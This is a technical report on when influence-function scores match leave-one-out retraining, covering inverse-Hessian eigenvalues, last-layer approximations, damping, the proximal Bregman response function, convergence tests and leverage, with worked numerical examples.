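# When influence functions match leave-one-out retraining in converged models, and when the last layer is enough: the role of dominant inverse-Hessian eigenvalues

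## What influence functions estimate and the two approximations in question

An influence function estimates how a trained model's predictions would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight in training. It comes from robust statistics, where researchers in the 1970s and 1980s used it to find the data points that a regression depended on most. Their datasets were tiny. A 1980 paper by Cook and Weisberg, for example, worked with 24 examples and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang (2017) brought the method to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. People now use it to find mislabelled training data and to trace a model's errors to the training examples that caused them.

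An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect, which is how much the loss on a test example changes when one training example is removed and the model is retrained. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's prediction is. Measuring the effect directly takes one retraining per training example, so a dataset of 50,000 images needs 50,000 retrainings. An influence function needs only the existing model, but for a large network the calculation still takes a lot of compute, so many people apply it to the last layer alone. This adds a second approximation, and either one can fail without the other.

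### A bowl with two curvatures

Training looks for parameters $\theta$, the adjustable numbers in the model, that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples small. Write $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on example $z$. The training loss is then

$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta).$$

Its gradient $\nabla R$ lists the slope in each parameter, and at a minimum every slope is zero. Its Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature, or how quickly the slopes change as the parameters move.

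Suppose a model has only two parameters and its training loss is

$$R(\theta)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\theta_1^2+0.01\,\theta_2^2\right).$$

This is a bowl with its lowest point at zero, steep along $\theta_1$ and very shallow along $\theta_2$. A step of length 1 from there raises the loss by 0.5 along $\theta_1$ but only by 0.005 along $\theta_2$.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning it, and the eigenvalue is the factor. Here the eigenvectors of $H$ are the two axes, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01. The inverse $H^{-1}$ is the matrix that undoes $H$. It has the same eigenvectors and the reciprocal eigenvalues, 1 and 100, so the flattest direction of the loss has the largest inverse-Hessian eigenvalue. (In a real network an eigenvector usually mixes many parameters, which will matter once the last layer comes in.)

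The inverse Hessian is useful because it converts a tilt into a shift of the minimum. If we tilt the bowl by adding a slope of 0.1 in both directions, the new minimum lies where the bowl's own slope cancels the tilt, at $\theta_1=-0.1$ and $\theta_2=-10$. The minimum moves a hundred times further along the flat direction. Removing a training example amounts to a tilt of this kind.

### From removal to a formula

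Let $\hat\theta$ be the trained parameters and $z$ the example to remove. Give $z$ an extra weight $\epsilon$ and let $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ minimise $R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$. This minimiser, as a function of $\epsilon$, is what *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) and related papers term the response function. At $\epsilon=0$ it is the model we have. At $\epsilon=-1/n$ the extra term cancels $z$ out of the average, which gives the leave-one-out model. (The remaining sum still carries a factor of $1/n$ where $1/(n-1)$ would be the true average, but a constant factor does not move the minimum.)

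The gradient at the new minimum is zero:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0.$$

Now write $\Delta=\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta$ for the displacement and expand both gradients around $\hat\theta$:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta)+H\Delta+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)+\epsilon\nabla^2L(z,\hat\theta)\Delta+\dots=0.$$

Getting from here to the influence score takes four steps, each with its own assumption:

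1. Training has reached a minimum. Then $\nabla R(\hat\theta)=0$ and the first term disappears. If training stopped early, the term stays, and $\Delta$ picks up an extra piece $-H^{-1}\nabla R(\hat\theta)$. That piece is training the model still had left to do, and it has nothing to do with $z$.
2. The weight change is small. Then $\Delta$ is roughly proportional to $\epsilon$, so the fourth term is of order $\epsilon^2$. Dropping it and the other higher-order terms leaves $H\Delta\approx-\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$.
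3. The Hessian is positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are above zero. Then we can invert it and get $\Delta\approx-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. A zero eigenvalue would leave the displacement undefined in that direction. With a negative one, $\hat\theta$ sits on a ridge, and the formula sends the parameters uphill.
4. The test loss is close to linear over the displacement. Its change is then the test gradient times $\Delta$, again without higher-order terms.

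Setting $\epsilon=-1/n$ gives the prediction for the leave-one-out effect:

$$L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z})-L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The influence score is the right-hand side without the $1/n$. A positive score means that removing $z$ raises the test loss, so $z$ was helpful. Koh and Liang's score measures the effect of adding weight to $z$, so it has the opposite sign. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sign as this report.

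*On Influence Functions, Classification Influence, Relative Influence, Memorization and Generalization* (Kounavis, Dia and Ramazanli, 2023) keeps the dropped terms throughout its derivation, with separate names for those from the parameters' response to $\epsilon$, the training loss, the removed example's loss and the test loss. The formula predicts the leave-one-out effect when the combined contribution of these terms is negligible. For a smooth loss with an invertible Hessian, they all vanish as $\epsilon$ approaches zero, so the score is an exact derivative. But removing an example is a finite step of size $1/n$. Even with 50,000 examples, a gradient component of 1 along a direction with curvature 0.00001 gives a predicted displacement of 2, which may be well outside the region where a quadratic describes the loss.

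Neural networks usually violate the assumptions behind influence functions. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the networks' loss surfaces often have zero or negative curvature in some directions, and that developers rarely train the networks to convergence.

### The score as a sum over directions

Let $q_i$ be the eigenvectors of $H$, each of length 1, and $\lambda_i$ their eigenvalues. Write $g$ for the training example's gradient and $g_{\text{test}}$ for the test example's. The influence score splits into one term per direction:

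$$g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}g=\sum_i\frac{(q_i^\top g_{\text{test}})\,(q_i^\top g)}{\lambda_i}.$$

Each term is the test component times the training component, divided by the curvature. If, in the bowl example, the test gradient is $(1,\;0.2)$ and the training gradient is $(1,\;-0.2)$, the steep direction contributes $1\times1/1=1$ and the flat direction contributes $0.2\times(-0.2)/0.01=-4$. The score is $-3$, so removing the example should lower the test loss. A plain dot product of the two gradients is $0.96$, which has the wrong sign because it gives the flat direction almost no weight.

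Koh and Liang explain the division by curvature as the "resistance" of the other training examples. Moving the parameters in a steep direction would raise the loss on many of those examples, which limits how far the parameters move. In a flat direction the loss would rise on few of them, so one example can move the parameters a long way.

Flat directions don't necessarily dominate the score, because gradients also tend to be small along them. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy (the standard classification loss), the usual substitute for the Hessian, introduced below, equals the average outer product of each gradient with itself, provided the labels are drawn from the model's own predicted probabilities. The average squared gradient component along $q_i$ is then exactly $\lambda_i$. A typical component is therefore $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, and two typical examples contribute a term of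 size about 1 in every direction, steep or flat. In the bowl, a typical component along the flat direction would be 0.1. The two components above were each 0.2, twice that size, so the flat term was 4. Low-curvature directions dominate the score when the two examples have unusually large components along them, or when there are a great many such directions. Large networks plausibly have that many, and real labels, especially wrong ones, can produce unusually large components.

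### Making the score computable

Computing the score as written requires forming the Hessian and inverting it. According to Koh and Liang, this takes on the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations for $n$ training examples and $p$ parameters. With a million parameters, the $p^3$ term alone is $10^{18}$ operations, and the Hessian has $10^{12}$ entries.

The score requires only the vector $H^{-1}g_{\text{test}}$, an inverse-Hessian-vector product, rather than the whole inverse. Multiplying the Hessian by a vector takes about as long as computing a gradient and does not require storing the matrix, so an iterative solver can approximate this vector through repeated multiplications. Conjugate gradients, for example, finds it by minimising $\tfrac12t^\top Ht-g_{\text{test}}^\top t$ over $t$. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*,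 note that another common solver, based on a series expansion of the inverse, can take thousands of iterations. The main alternative is EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature from two much smaller matrices. It is faster but biased. With either approach, the same vector can be used to score every training example. Each score takes one dot product with that example's gradient, although computing all the gradients still requires a pass over the training set.

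Solvers also need a matrix without negative eigenvalues. The standard choice is the Gauss-Newton Hessian. If a network has outputs $f$, the chain rule splits the Hessian of its loss on one example into

$$\nabla^2L=J^\top(\nabla_f^2L)\,J+\sum_k\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_k}\nabla^2f_k,$$

where $J$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. The Gauss-Newton Hessian, $G$, is the average of the first part over the training set. The second part can have eigenvalues of either sign, and *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) gives its removal as the reason why $G$ is a natural matrix to invert. The first part has no negative eigenvalues whenever the loss is convex in the network's raw outputs, a condition that cross-entropy meets, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes. The discarded part shrinks as the model fits its training data, because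 the factors $\partial L/\partial f_k$ go to zero.

$G$ can still have zero eigenvalues, and it must have some if the network has more parameters than training examples times outputs. Damping deals with these by adding a positive constant $\delta$ to every eigenvalue before inversion, so the denominator of each term in the sum is $\lambda_i+\delta$. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes this as the standard practical remedy for the singular Hessians of deep networks.

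Damping can change the sign of an influence score. In the bowl, $\delta=0.01$ barely changes the steep term but halves the flat one, which moves the score from $-3$ to about $-1$. With $\delta=0.1$, the steep term is 0.91 and the flat term is $-0.36$, so the score becomes $+0.55$ and the example goes from harmful to helpful, although the model and data are unchanged. A damped score may therefore estimate the result of another experiment better than it estimates the result of leave-one-out retraining. The usual candidate is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which penalises movement away from the trained model.

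### Last-layer influence

One way to cut the cost further is to use fewer parameters. Split the network into a featurizer, which is every layer before the last and turns an input into a list of features, and the last layer, which classifies those features. With the last layer's parameters listed first, the gradient and the Hessian split accordingly:

$$g=\begin{pmatrix}g_C\\g_F\end{pmatrix},\qquad H=\begin{pmatrix}H_C&A\\A^\top&B\end{pmatrix}.$$

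Last-layer influence is the same score as full-model influence, but computed with only the last layer's gradients and Hessian, $g_{C,\text{test}}^\top H_C^{-1}g_C$. Both are cases of subset influence, which can use any chosen part of the parameters. The last-layer score leaves out the featurizer's gradients $g_F$. It also ignores $A$, the curvature that links the featurizer and the last layer, so $H_C^{-1}$ generally differs from the last-layer block of the full inverse.

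Kounavis and colleagues have in mind models with hundreds of millions of parameters and last layers with thousands, so using only the last layer shrinks the matrix from quadrillions of entries to millions. In *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026) scored the training examples of a small image classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Last-layer scores took 30 seconds per model, and full-network scores took 2.2 hours, about 260 times as long.

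The last-layer influence score predicts what would happen if someone removed a training example and retrained only the last layer, with the features fixed. In an ordinary network, the removed example also shaped the features, so, as Kounavis and colleagues state, last-layer influence does not itself measure the change in loss when a training example is absent. They propose it as a lightweight stand-in for full-model influence.

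### Two approximations, two ways to fail

A person who computes a last-layer score and reads it as a leave-one-out effect relies on two separate claims.

The first is that last-layer influence is close to full-model influence. This depends only on matrices and gradients at one fixed set of parameters, so one can check it without retraining, at least on a model small enough for the full calculation. In the bowl example, the full-model score is $-3$. If the last layer is $\theta_1$ alone, the last-layer score is $1$, which has the wrong sign. If the last layer is $\theta_2$, the score is $-4$, which has the right sign and roughly the right size. Kounavis and colleagues give the general condition that the dominant inverse-Hessian eigenvalues and their eigenvectors should belong to the last layer.

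The second claim is that full-model influence, divided by $n$, is close to the leave-one-out effect. It depends on the derivation's four assumptions and on what "retraining" means for a network that can end up with many different parameter values. Checking it requires retraining the network.

Either approximation can hold without the other. When a classifier is trained on top of a frozen featurizer, the last layer contains all the trained parameters, so the first approximation is exact and whether the score predicts retraining depends entirely on the second. In a small network trained to a clean minimum, full-model scores could match retraining well while last-layer scores miss most of the effect, if the flat directions lie in earlier layers.

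The errors can also cancel. If retraining in the bowl example produced an effect of $+1/n$, the last-layer score of 1 would look perfect, even though both approximations had failed. So a last-layer score's success on some task is weak evidence that it approximates the full-model score. Dorseuil and colleagues used influence to look for the training examples most exposed to membership inference, an attack that guesses whether an example was in the training set. On CIFAR-10, the top 1% by last-layer influence contained 24% of the most exposed 1%, while the top 1% by full-network influence contained 15%. But their solver needed a damping of 10 to converge on the full network, which they say alters the estimates, and attack success is a different target from the leave-one-out effect. The result favours the last layer for finding exposed examples but doesn't test either approximation.

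Most published evaluations measure agreement with retraining through the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Computing it involves drawing random subsets of the training data (typically 100 subsets, each with half the examples), retraining on each one, and recording the model's output on a test example. The prediction for a subset is the sum of the influence scores of its examples. LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and recorded outputs, averaged over test examples. A score of 1 means the predictions order the subsets perfectly, and 0 means there is no rank correlation. With the removal sign, a larger sum predicts a lower test loss, so if the recorded output is the loss, it must be negated before computing the correlation.

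Good values are lower than a newcomer might expect. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, report values between 0.43 and 0.50 on four image datasets. Wang and colleagues reach about 0.5 in many settings with accurate inverse-Hessian-vector products, and often 0.6 when they average the scores of several trained models. Obtaining the ground truth takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues had to fine-tune 1,000 copies of the language model GPT-2 to get it for that model.

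LDS also measures something different from the leave-one-out effect. It removes half the data at once, treats the effects of single examples as additive, and depends only on the order of the predictions, not their size. When applied to last-layer scores, it tests both approximations together, so a practitioner can't tell from a low value whether the last layer was too small a part of the model or whether the full-model score would have failed too.

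## Choosing the retraining target and checking convergence

The instruction to retrain without an example is ambiguous unless training can end at only one point. Training has a single end point for linear models with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. But a neural network's loss usually has many minima, and the one training reaches depends on where it starts.

The result of leave-one-out retraining can depend on where retraining starts, as a model with two parameters shows. The model predicts $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$, and its loss is half the squared error. Training example A has the input $(1,0)$, example B has the input $(0,1)$, and both have the target 1. Gradient descent from $(0,0)$ ends at $(1,1)$, where both losses are zero. If we remove B, the training loss no longer depends on $\theta_2$, so $\theta_2$ stays at its starting value. Retraining from $(0,0)$ then ends at $(1,0)$,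 and the loss on a test example identical to B rises from 0 to 0.5. If we continue from the trained model instead, the parameters stay at $(1,1)$ and the test loss stays at 0.

Retraining from the original starting point is a cold start, and continuing from the trained parameters is a warm start. B's influence score is 0 because its gradient is zero at $(1,1)$, so here the score matches the warm-start result and misses the whole cold-start effect. But people who ask what an example contributed to a model usually mean the cold-start effect.

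Weight decay removes the ambiguity in this model, since it pulls $\theta_2$ to 0 from either start once B is gone. (The score would still understate the fall, because B has high leverage.)

### Five sources of disagreement

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. They trained each network for a fixed number of epochs (passes over the data), which gave parameters $\theta_s$ that were not necessarily at a minimum. Then they picked 20 random training examples and, for each one, went from true retraining to the influence estimate by changing one thing at a time:

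1. Retrain without the example from the original initialisation, for 1.5 times the original number of epochs.
2. Start from $\theta_s$ instead, and train for half the original number of epochs. The change in the result is the warm-start gap.
3. Add a penalty on the distance from $\theta_s$, which is what damping amounts to. This gives the proximity gap.
4. Replace the training loss with one that $\theta_s$ already minimises, so that extra epochs no longer improve the general fit. This gives the non-convergence gap.
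5. Replace the network and the loss with their local approximations around $\theta_s$. This gives the linearisation error.
6. Compute the influence estimate with LiSSA, the series-expansion solver. This gives the solver error.

They measured each change as the average distance between the two networks' outputs on the training data. This distance depends on the number and scale of a network's outputs, so values in the table below are best compared within a row.

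| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two medical datasets | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, Concrete (strength of concrete) | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, FashionMNIST (clothing images) | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
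| AlexNet, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank (English text) | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

For logistic regression, which was trained with weight decay to full convergence, every part of the disagreement between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining is zero to three decimals. In the neural networks, nearly all of the disagreement comes from the starting point, the penalty and unfinished training. Linearisation and solver errors are tiny except in the transformer, which was trained for only 10 epochs.

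The AlexNet row suggests that convergence alone won't fix the problem. The network's small non-convergence gap indicates that it was close to a minimum, and its proximity gap is almost zero, but its warm-start gap is still 13.4. It was also trained with weight decay at an ordinary strength of 0.0005. The experiment was lenient, because the cold-start runs reused the original initialisation and, for the original number of epochs, the original batch order. A fresh random seed would add retraining noise.

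Bae and colleagues also varied the settings of a small MNIST network. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and more weight decay reduced all five parts. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap.

### The proximal Bregman response function

The replaced training loss, together with the penalty, defines the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). In this report's notation it is

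$$\theta_{\text{PBRF}}(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),f(\theta_s,x_i)\big)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac{\delta}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2,$$

with $\epsilon=-1/n$ for a removal. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss $\ell_i$, as a function of the network's output $y$, rises above its tangent at the old output $y_s$:

$$D_i(y,y_s)=\ell_i(y)-\ell_i(y_s)-\nabla\ell_i(y_s)^\top(y-y_s).$$

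For squared error, this is half the squared distance between the new and old outputs. For cross-entropy, it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new predicted probabilities. The true labels cancel in both cases, so the first term of the PBRF keeps the model's predictions as they are, including the wrong ones. The second term raises the loss on $z$, and the third keeps the parameters close to $\theta_s$.

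At $\epsilon=0$ the trained parameters minimise this objective exactly, whether or not training had converged. The slope of $D_i$ with respect to the outputs is zero there, so the part of the Hessian that the Gauss-Newton approximation discards really is zero. The derivation from the previous section then gives

$$\theta_{\text{PBRF}}(\epsilon)-\theta_s\approx-\epsilon\,(G+\delta I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta_s).$$

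The damped Gauss-Newton score is the exact derivative of the PBRF, so the only errors in using it to estimate the PBRF come from linearisation and the solver. It looks like a crude approximation when the target is the leave-one-out effect.

In practice, influence estimates match the PBRF closely. For four convolutional networks on MNIST, Bae and colleagues found that influence estimates of the change in test loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.81 to 0.99 with the PBRF, compared with −0.28 to 0.51 for warm-start retraining and −0.19 to 0.45 for cold-start retraining. These numbers are rough because so few removals were tested per model, and the rank correlation with the PBRF was only 0.52 for one of the networks, but the Pearson correlations were clearly higher with the PBRF than with retraining. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended the comparison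 to a language model with 810 million parameters. There the researchers could only approximate the PBRF, using many optimisation steps, and influence estimates that used curvature again matched it better than plain gradient dot products did. A survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents the PBRF as the classical way to drop the unrealistic assumptions.

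### Whether the PBRF is the right target

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that the PBRF's objective is tailored to be closer to influence functions. A high correlation with the PBRF therefore mostly confirms that the removal is small enough for a linear approximation and that the solver works.

The PBRF also differs from the quantity most users want. A model that learns from an example and then unlearns it, while keeping its predictions on everything else, may not resemble a model that never saw the example. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* acknowledges that influence functions probably miss large reorganisations of a network during training, and it does not test how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena of interest.

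Bae and colleagues reply that the usual applications don't need exact leave-one-out effects. They gave random labels to 10% of the examples in a subset of MNIST and ranked all the examples by how much removing each one would affect its own loss. Checking the top 20% of the PBRF ranking uncovered over 80% of the corrupted examples, and influence functions also beat random inspection. This supports using the scores to decide which examples to look at first. It is weaker support for stronger claims, because random inspection was the only baseline, and a simpler score such as the training loss might also find badly fitted examples. Claiming that a model would have behaved differently without a certain document still requires evidence from retraining.

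Their other, stronger argument is that if training stopped early, a warm-start run without $z$ mostly shows the effect of training for longer rather than the effect of removing $z$.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, instead defend the link to retraining. They hold the initialisation and batch order fixed and differentiate through every training step, which gives the effect of slightly lowering an example's weight from the beginning of training. They prove that, under certain conditions, this derivative converges to the influence function plus a component that lies along directions of exactly zero curvature and depends on the history of the run. On the Concrete data, the correlation between the two predictions rose to about 90% late in training. In their view, leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy", because removing one example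 shifts the distribution of possible trained models too slightly for a few runs to reveal.

This improves on the usual derivation because it doesn't need a convex loss. But the proof requires the nonzero Hessian eigenvalues to stay a fixed distance above zero, and eigenvalues close to zero are the ones that matter most here. The proof also applies only to slightly changing an example's weight, not to removing the example. In the model with examples A and B, gradient descent from $(0,0)$ takes $\theta_2$ to 1 for any positive weight on B. The derivative of $\theta_2$ with respect to that weight is therefore zero, as the influence function predicts, but $\theta_2$ stays at 0 when the weight is zero.

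Wei and colleagues propose a compromise between the PBRF and full retraining for people who have only the final model. The model is trained further twice, with and without the example, and the difference is averaged over random batch orders. Subtracting one run from the other largely cancels the effect of the extra training. Bae and colleagues had tried much the same thing on four datasets, and the correlation with influence estimates was between 0.52 and 0.92, compared with between 0.05 and 0.44 for a plain warm start. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, however, standard influence solvers held a steady similarity to further training as the runs got longer, but never matched the similarity that plain gradient dot products reached early on. The similarity was much lower for images and text than for tabular data.

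The retraining target should depend on the purpose. Cold-start retraining is the right target for claims about what another dataset would have produced. The difference between two further-training runs is better for studying how sensitive an existing model is to an example. The PBRF is a good check on the code and the solver. If a damped Gauss-Newton score doesn't match it, the likely cause is a numerical problem or a removal too large for a linear approximation.

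### Flat directions converge last

Every one of these comparisons is easier to interpret if the model has converged, and the usual signs of convergence are unreliable in low-curvature directions. Suppose that near a minimum the parameters are off by $u$ along a Hessian eigenvector with curvature $c$. The slope in that direction is $cu$, so a gradient descent step of size $\eta$ leaves an error of $(1-\eta c)u$. After $T$ steps,

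$$u_T=(1-\eta c)^T u_0\approx e^{-\eta cT}u_0.$$

With a step size of 0.1 and 100,000 steps, $\eta T$ is 10,000. At a curvature of 0.01, the fraction of the original error that remains is $e^{-100}$, or practically zero. At 0.0001 it is $e^{-1}$, or 37%, and at 0.00001 it is about 90%.

The gradient can be very small while the parameters are still far from the minimum along a low-curvature direction. If the error along a direction with curvature 0.0001 started at 10 and has fallen to 3.7, the slope is only 0.00037. Removing the remaining error would lower the training loss by about 0.0007, so the training curve looks converged. The inverse Hessian, however, multiplies the slope by 10,000 and recovers the full distance of 3.7.

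With 50,000 training examples and a gradient component of 0.01, which is typical at this curvature, the predicted displacement from removing one example is $0.01/(50{,}000\times0.0001)=0.002$. The leftover error is more than a thousand times larger, so a warm-start run without a control run would mostly measure that error.

The response to a removal is just as slow. If $g$ now stands for the example's gradient component in this direction, then $T$ further steps produce a displacement of

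$$\frac{g}{nc}\left(1-e^{-\eta cT}\right).$$

When $\eta cT$ is small, this is close to $\eta Tg/n$, which doesn't depend on the curvature. Short further training therefore behaves like a plain gradient dot product, which probably explains why Wei and colleagues found that dot products did best early on. Stopping after $T$ steps also acts much like damping of about $1/(\eta T)$, or 0.0001 in this example.

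These rates are for gradient descent with a fixed step size. If the step size changes, the sum of the step sizes replaces $\eta T$. Momentum of 0.9 speeds up the slow directions roughly tenfold. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each parameter separately, so their rates do not follow the Hessian eigenvalues directly. Noise from small batches can keep the parameters moving around a minimum indefinitely.

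### A test for convergence

A better convergence test than the gradient norm reuses the vector $s=H^{-1}g_{\text{test}}$ from the influence calculation, so it needs almost no extra computation. Finishing training would change the test loss by about $-s^\top\nabla R$. Because $\nabla R$ is the average of the training gradients, $s^\top\nabla R$ is the average influence score over the training set. Convergence therefore requires, at a minimum, that the influence scores for any test example average to zero.

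If they don't, minus the average is the predicted change in test loss from finishing training. A removal's predicted effect is smaller than the score by a factor of $n$, so a plain warm start measures it only if the sum of all the scores is small compared with the individual score of interest. That is a strict standard, and many networks will fail it. (With weight decay of strength $\gamma$, the penalty contributes $\gamma\theta$ to $\nabla R$ and $\gamma$ to every Hessian eigenvalue, but nothing to an individual example's gradient. The average score at a minimum is then $-\gamma s^\top\theta$.)

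Damping weakens the test because it hides leftover movement wherever the curvature is well below the damping constant. A useful further check is to repeat the test with less damping, or to train for twice as long and see whether the scores change. In the example above, doubling the number of steps would cut the remaining error from 37% to 14%.

A model that fails can still be useful. The difference between two further-training runs tolerates some unfinished training. Wei and colleagues also derive a corrected influence formula, which replaces the removed example's gradient with

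$$\nabla L(z,\theta_s)+\nabla^2L(z,\theta_s)\,\Delta_{\text{rest}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{rest}}$ is the movement that further training on the full dataset would cause. To first order, this is the example's gradient at the place where training would have ended. They left the correction out of their main experiments, as earlier methods did, so its practical value is unclear.

### When there is no minimum to reach

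Some models can't pass the test however long they train. If a classifier is trained without weight decay on separable data, meaning that some parameter setting classifies every example correctly, its cross-entropy loss has no minimum at finite parameter values. Doubling the last layer's weights and biases at such a setting doubles every margin and lowers the loss on every example. The total loss can therefore get arbitrarily close to zero as the parameters grow, but it can't reach zero.

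The simplest case has one parameter and the loss $\log(1+e^{-\theta})$ on every example. Let $p=1/(1+e^{\theta})$ be the probability of the wrong class. The slope is $-p$ and the curvature is $p(1-p)$, so the estimated distance to the minimum is $1/(1-p)$. At $\theta=10$ the slope is 0.000045, small enough to satisfy most stopping rules, but the estimated distance is still about 1 and stays near 1 as $\theta$ grows. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent reaches about 9.2 after 100,000 steps, and reaching 10.2 takes about 2.7 times as many steps in total.

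Weight decay fixes this. With a strength of 0.0005, the minimum in this example is at about 5.8. For a last layer on top of fixed features, weight decay also makes the minimum unique, so cold and warm starts agree. It keeps the curvature at or above 0.0005 in every direction, so after 100,000 steps of size 0.1, at most about 0.7% of an error near the minimum remains. Fitting only this layer doesn't require that many steps, because the problem is convex and a second-order optimiser such as L-BFGS, which Bae and colleagues used for logistic regression, can solve it accurately.

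In a full network, weight decay guarantees that a minimum exists but not that it is unique, as the AlexNet result shows. Damping cannot replace weight decay because it changes only the influence calculation, not the trained model.

### Fine-tuned language models

The best-known report of convergence trouble in language models, now a historical one, is *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. They counted how often the training example with the highest influence belonged to the same class as the test example. On a dataset of emotions, influence methods matched the class 27% to 33% of the time for Llama2-7b, against 89% for a simple comparison of the model's internal representations. The accuracy of the influence methods was poor and unstable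 across checkpoints, and the parameters kept moving after the training and validation losses had settled.

Li and colleagues attributed the failure to uncertain convergence, solver error, and a weak link between changes in parameters and changes in behaviour. Slow convergence in flat directions would keep the parameters moving at a stable loss, and so would cross-entropy without a minimum, but the experiment doesn't show how much either contributed. The scores that used curvature rose and fell with those that ignored it, which suggests that the inverse Hessian hardly affected them. The example whose removal changes the test loss most may not be from the same class as the test example, so low accuracy here doesn't measure the error against leave-one-out retraining.

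In later work, Wang and colleagues still list the warm-start assumption and non-convergence as two large sources of error, and suggest averaging over several trained models to help with the former. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without all the sentences with a certain grammatical or factual property. The high-influence examples were relevant on average, although they did not always have the property. This result is better than the 2024 results would suggest, but it concerns relevance and the removal of whole groups, so a single example's score could still be far from its leave-one-out effect.

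## Estimating the error against leave-one-out retraining

Even if a model has converged and has only one minimum, its influence scores usually differ from the leave-one-out effects, because the scores use a derivative to approximate the finite step of removing an example. In linear regression this error has an exact formula, which also explains many of the failures in more complicated models.

### The exact error in linear regression

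Suppose a model predicts $x^\top\theta$ and its loss is half the squared error. Let $r=y-x^\top\hat\theta$ be the residual of the example we want to remove, meaning its label minus the model's prediction. The example's gradient is $-rx$, and its own matrix of second derivatives is $xx^\top$. The influence estimate of the change in the parameters is therefore

$$\Delta_{\text{IF}}=-\frac{r}{n}H^{-1}x.$$

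The true change $\Delta$ has to bring the gradient of the remaining loss to zero. Without the example, the Hessian is $H-\frac1n xx^\top$ and the gradient at $\hat\theta$ is $\frac{r}{n}x$, so

$$\Big(H-\frac1n xx^\top\Big)\Delta=-\frac{r}{n}x,\qquad\text{or}\qquad H\Delta=-\frac1n\,x\,(r-x^\top\Delta).$$

The bracket on the right is the example's residual under the retrained model. So the influence formula would be exact if it used the new residual, but it uses the old one. The new one is larger because the retrained model no longer tries to fit this example. (The difference is the $\epsilon\nabla^2L\,\Delta$ term that the derivation of the influence score dropped.)

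To find out how much larger, multiply both sides by $x^\top H^{-1}$ and write $h=\frac1n x^\top H^{-1}x$ for the leverage. This gives $x^\top\Delta=-h(r-x^\top\Delta)$, so the new residual is $r/(1-h)$ and

$$\Delta=\frac{\Delta_{\text{IF}}}{1-h}.$$

Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, trace the formula to regression texts from around 1980. With a leverage of 0.01, the influence estimate is 1% too small, and with a leverage of 0.9, it is only a tenth of the true change. The estimated change in any test prediction is off by the same factor, because the prediction is linear in the parameters.

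The error is larger for the loss on the removed example, because that loss also grows with the square of the displacement. According to the formulas Dorseuil and colleagues derive for this case, the influence estimate is a third of the true rise in loss when the leverage is 0.5.

Leverage can also change the ranking of examples. If example A has a predicted effect of 1.0 on a test prediction and a leverage of 0.1, its true effect is 1.11. If example B has a predicted effect of 0.8 and a leverage of 0.5, its true effect is 1.6, so B should rank first.

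### Leverage along flat directions

Splitting $H^{-1}$ into its eigenvectors turns the leverage into a sum:

$$h=\sum_k\frac{(q_k^\top x)^2}{n\lambda_k}.$$

In linear regression without weight decay, $\lambda_k$ is the average squared component of the training inputs along $q_k$, so $n\lambda_k$ is the total. Each term is therefore the example's share of the total curvature in that direction.

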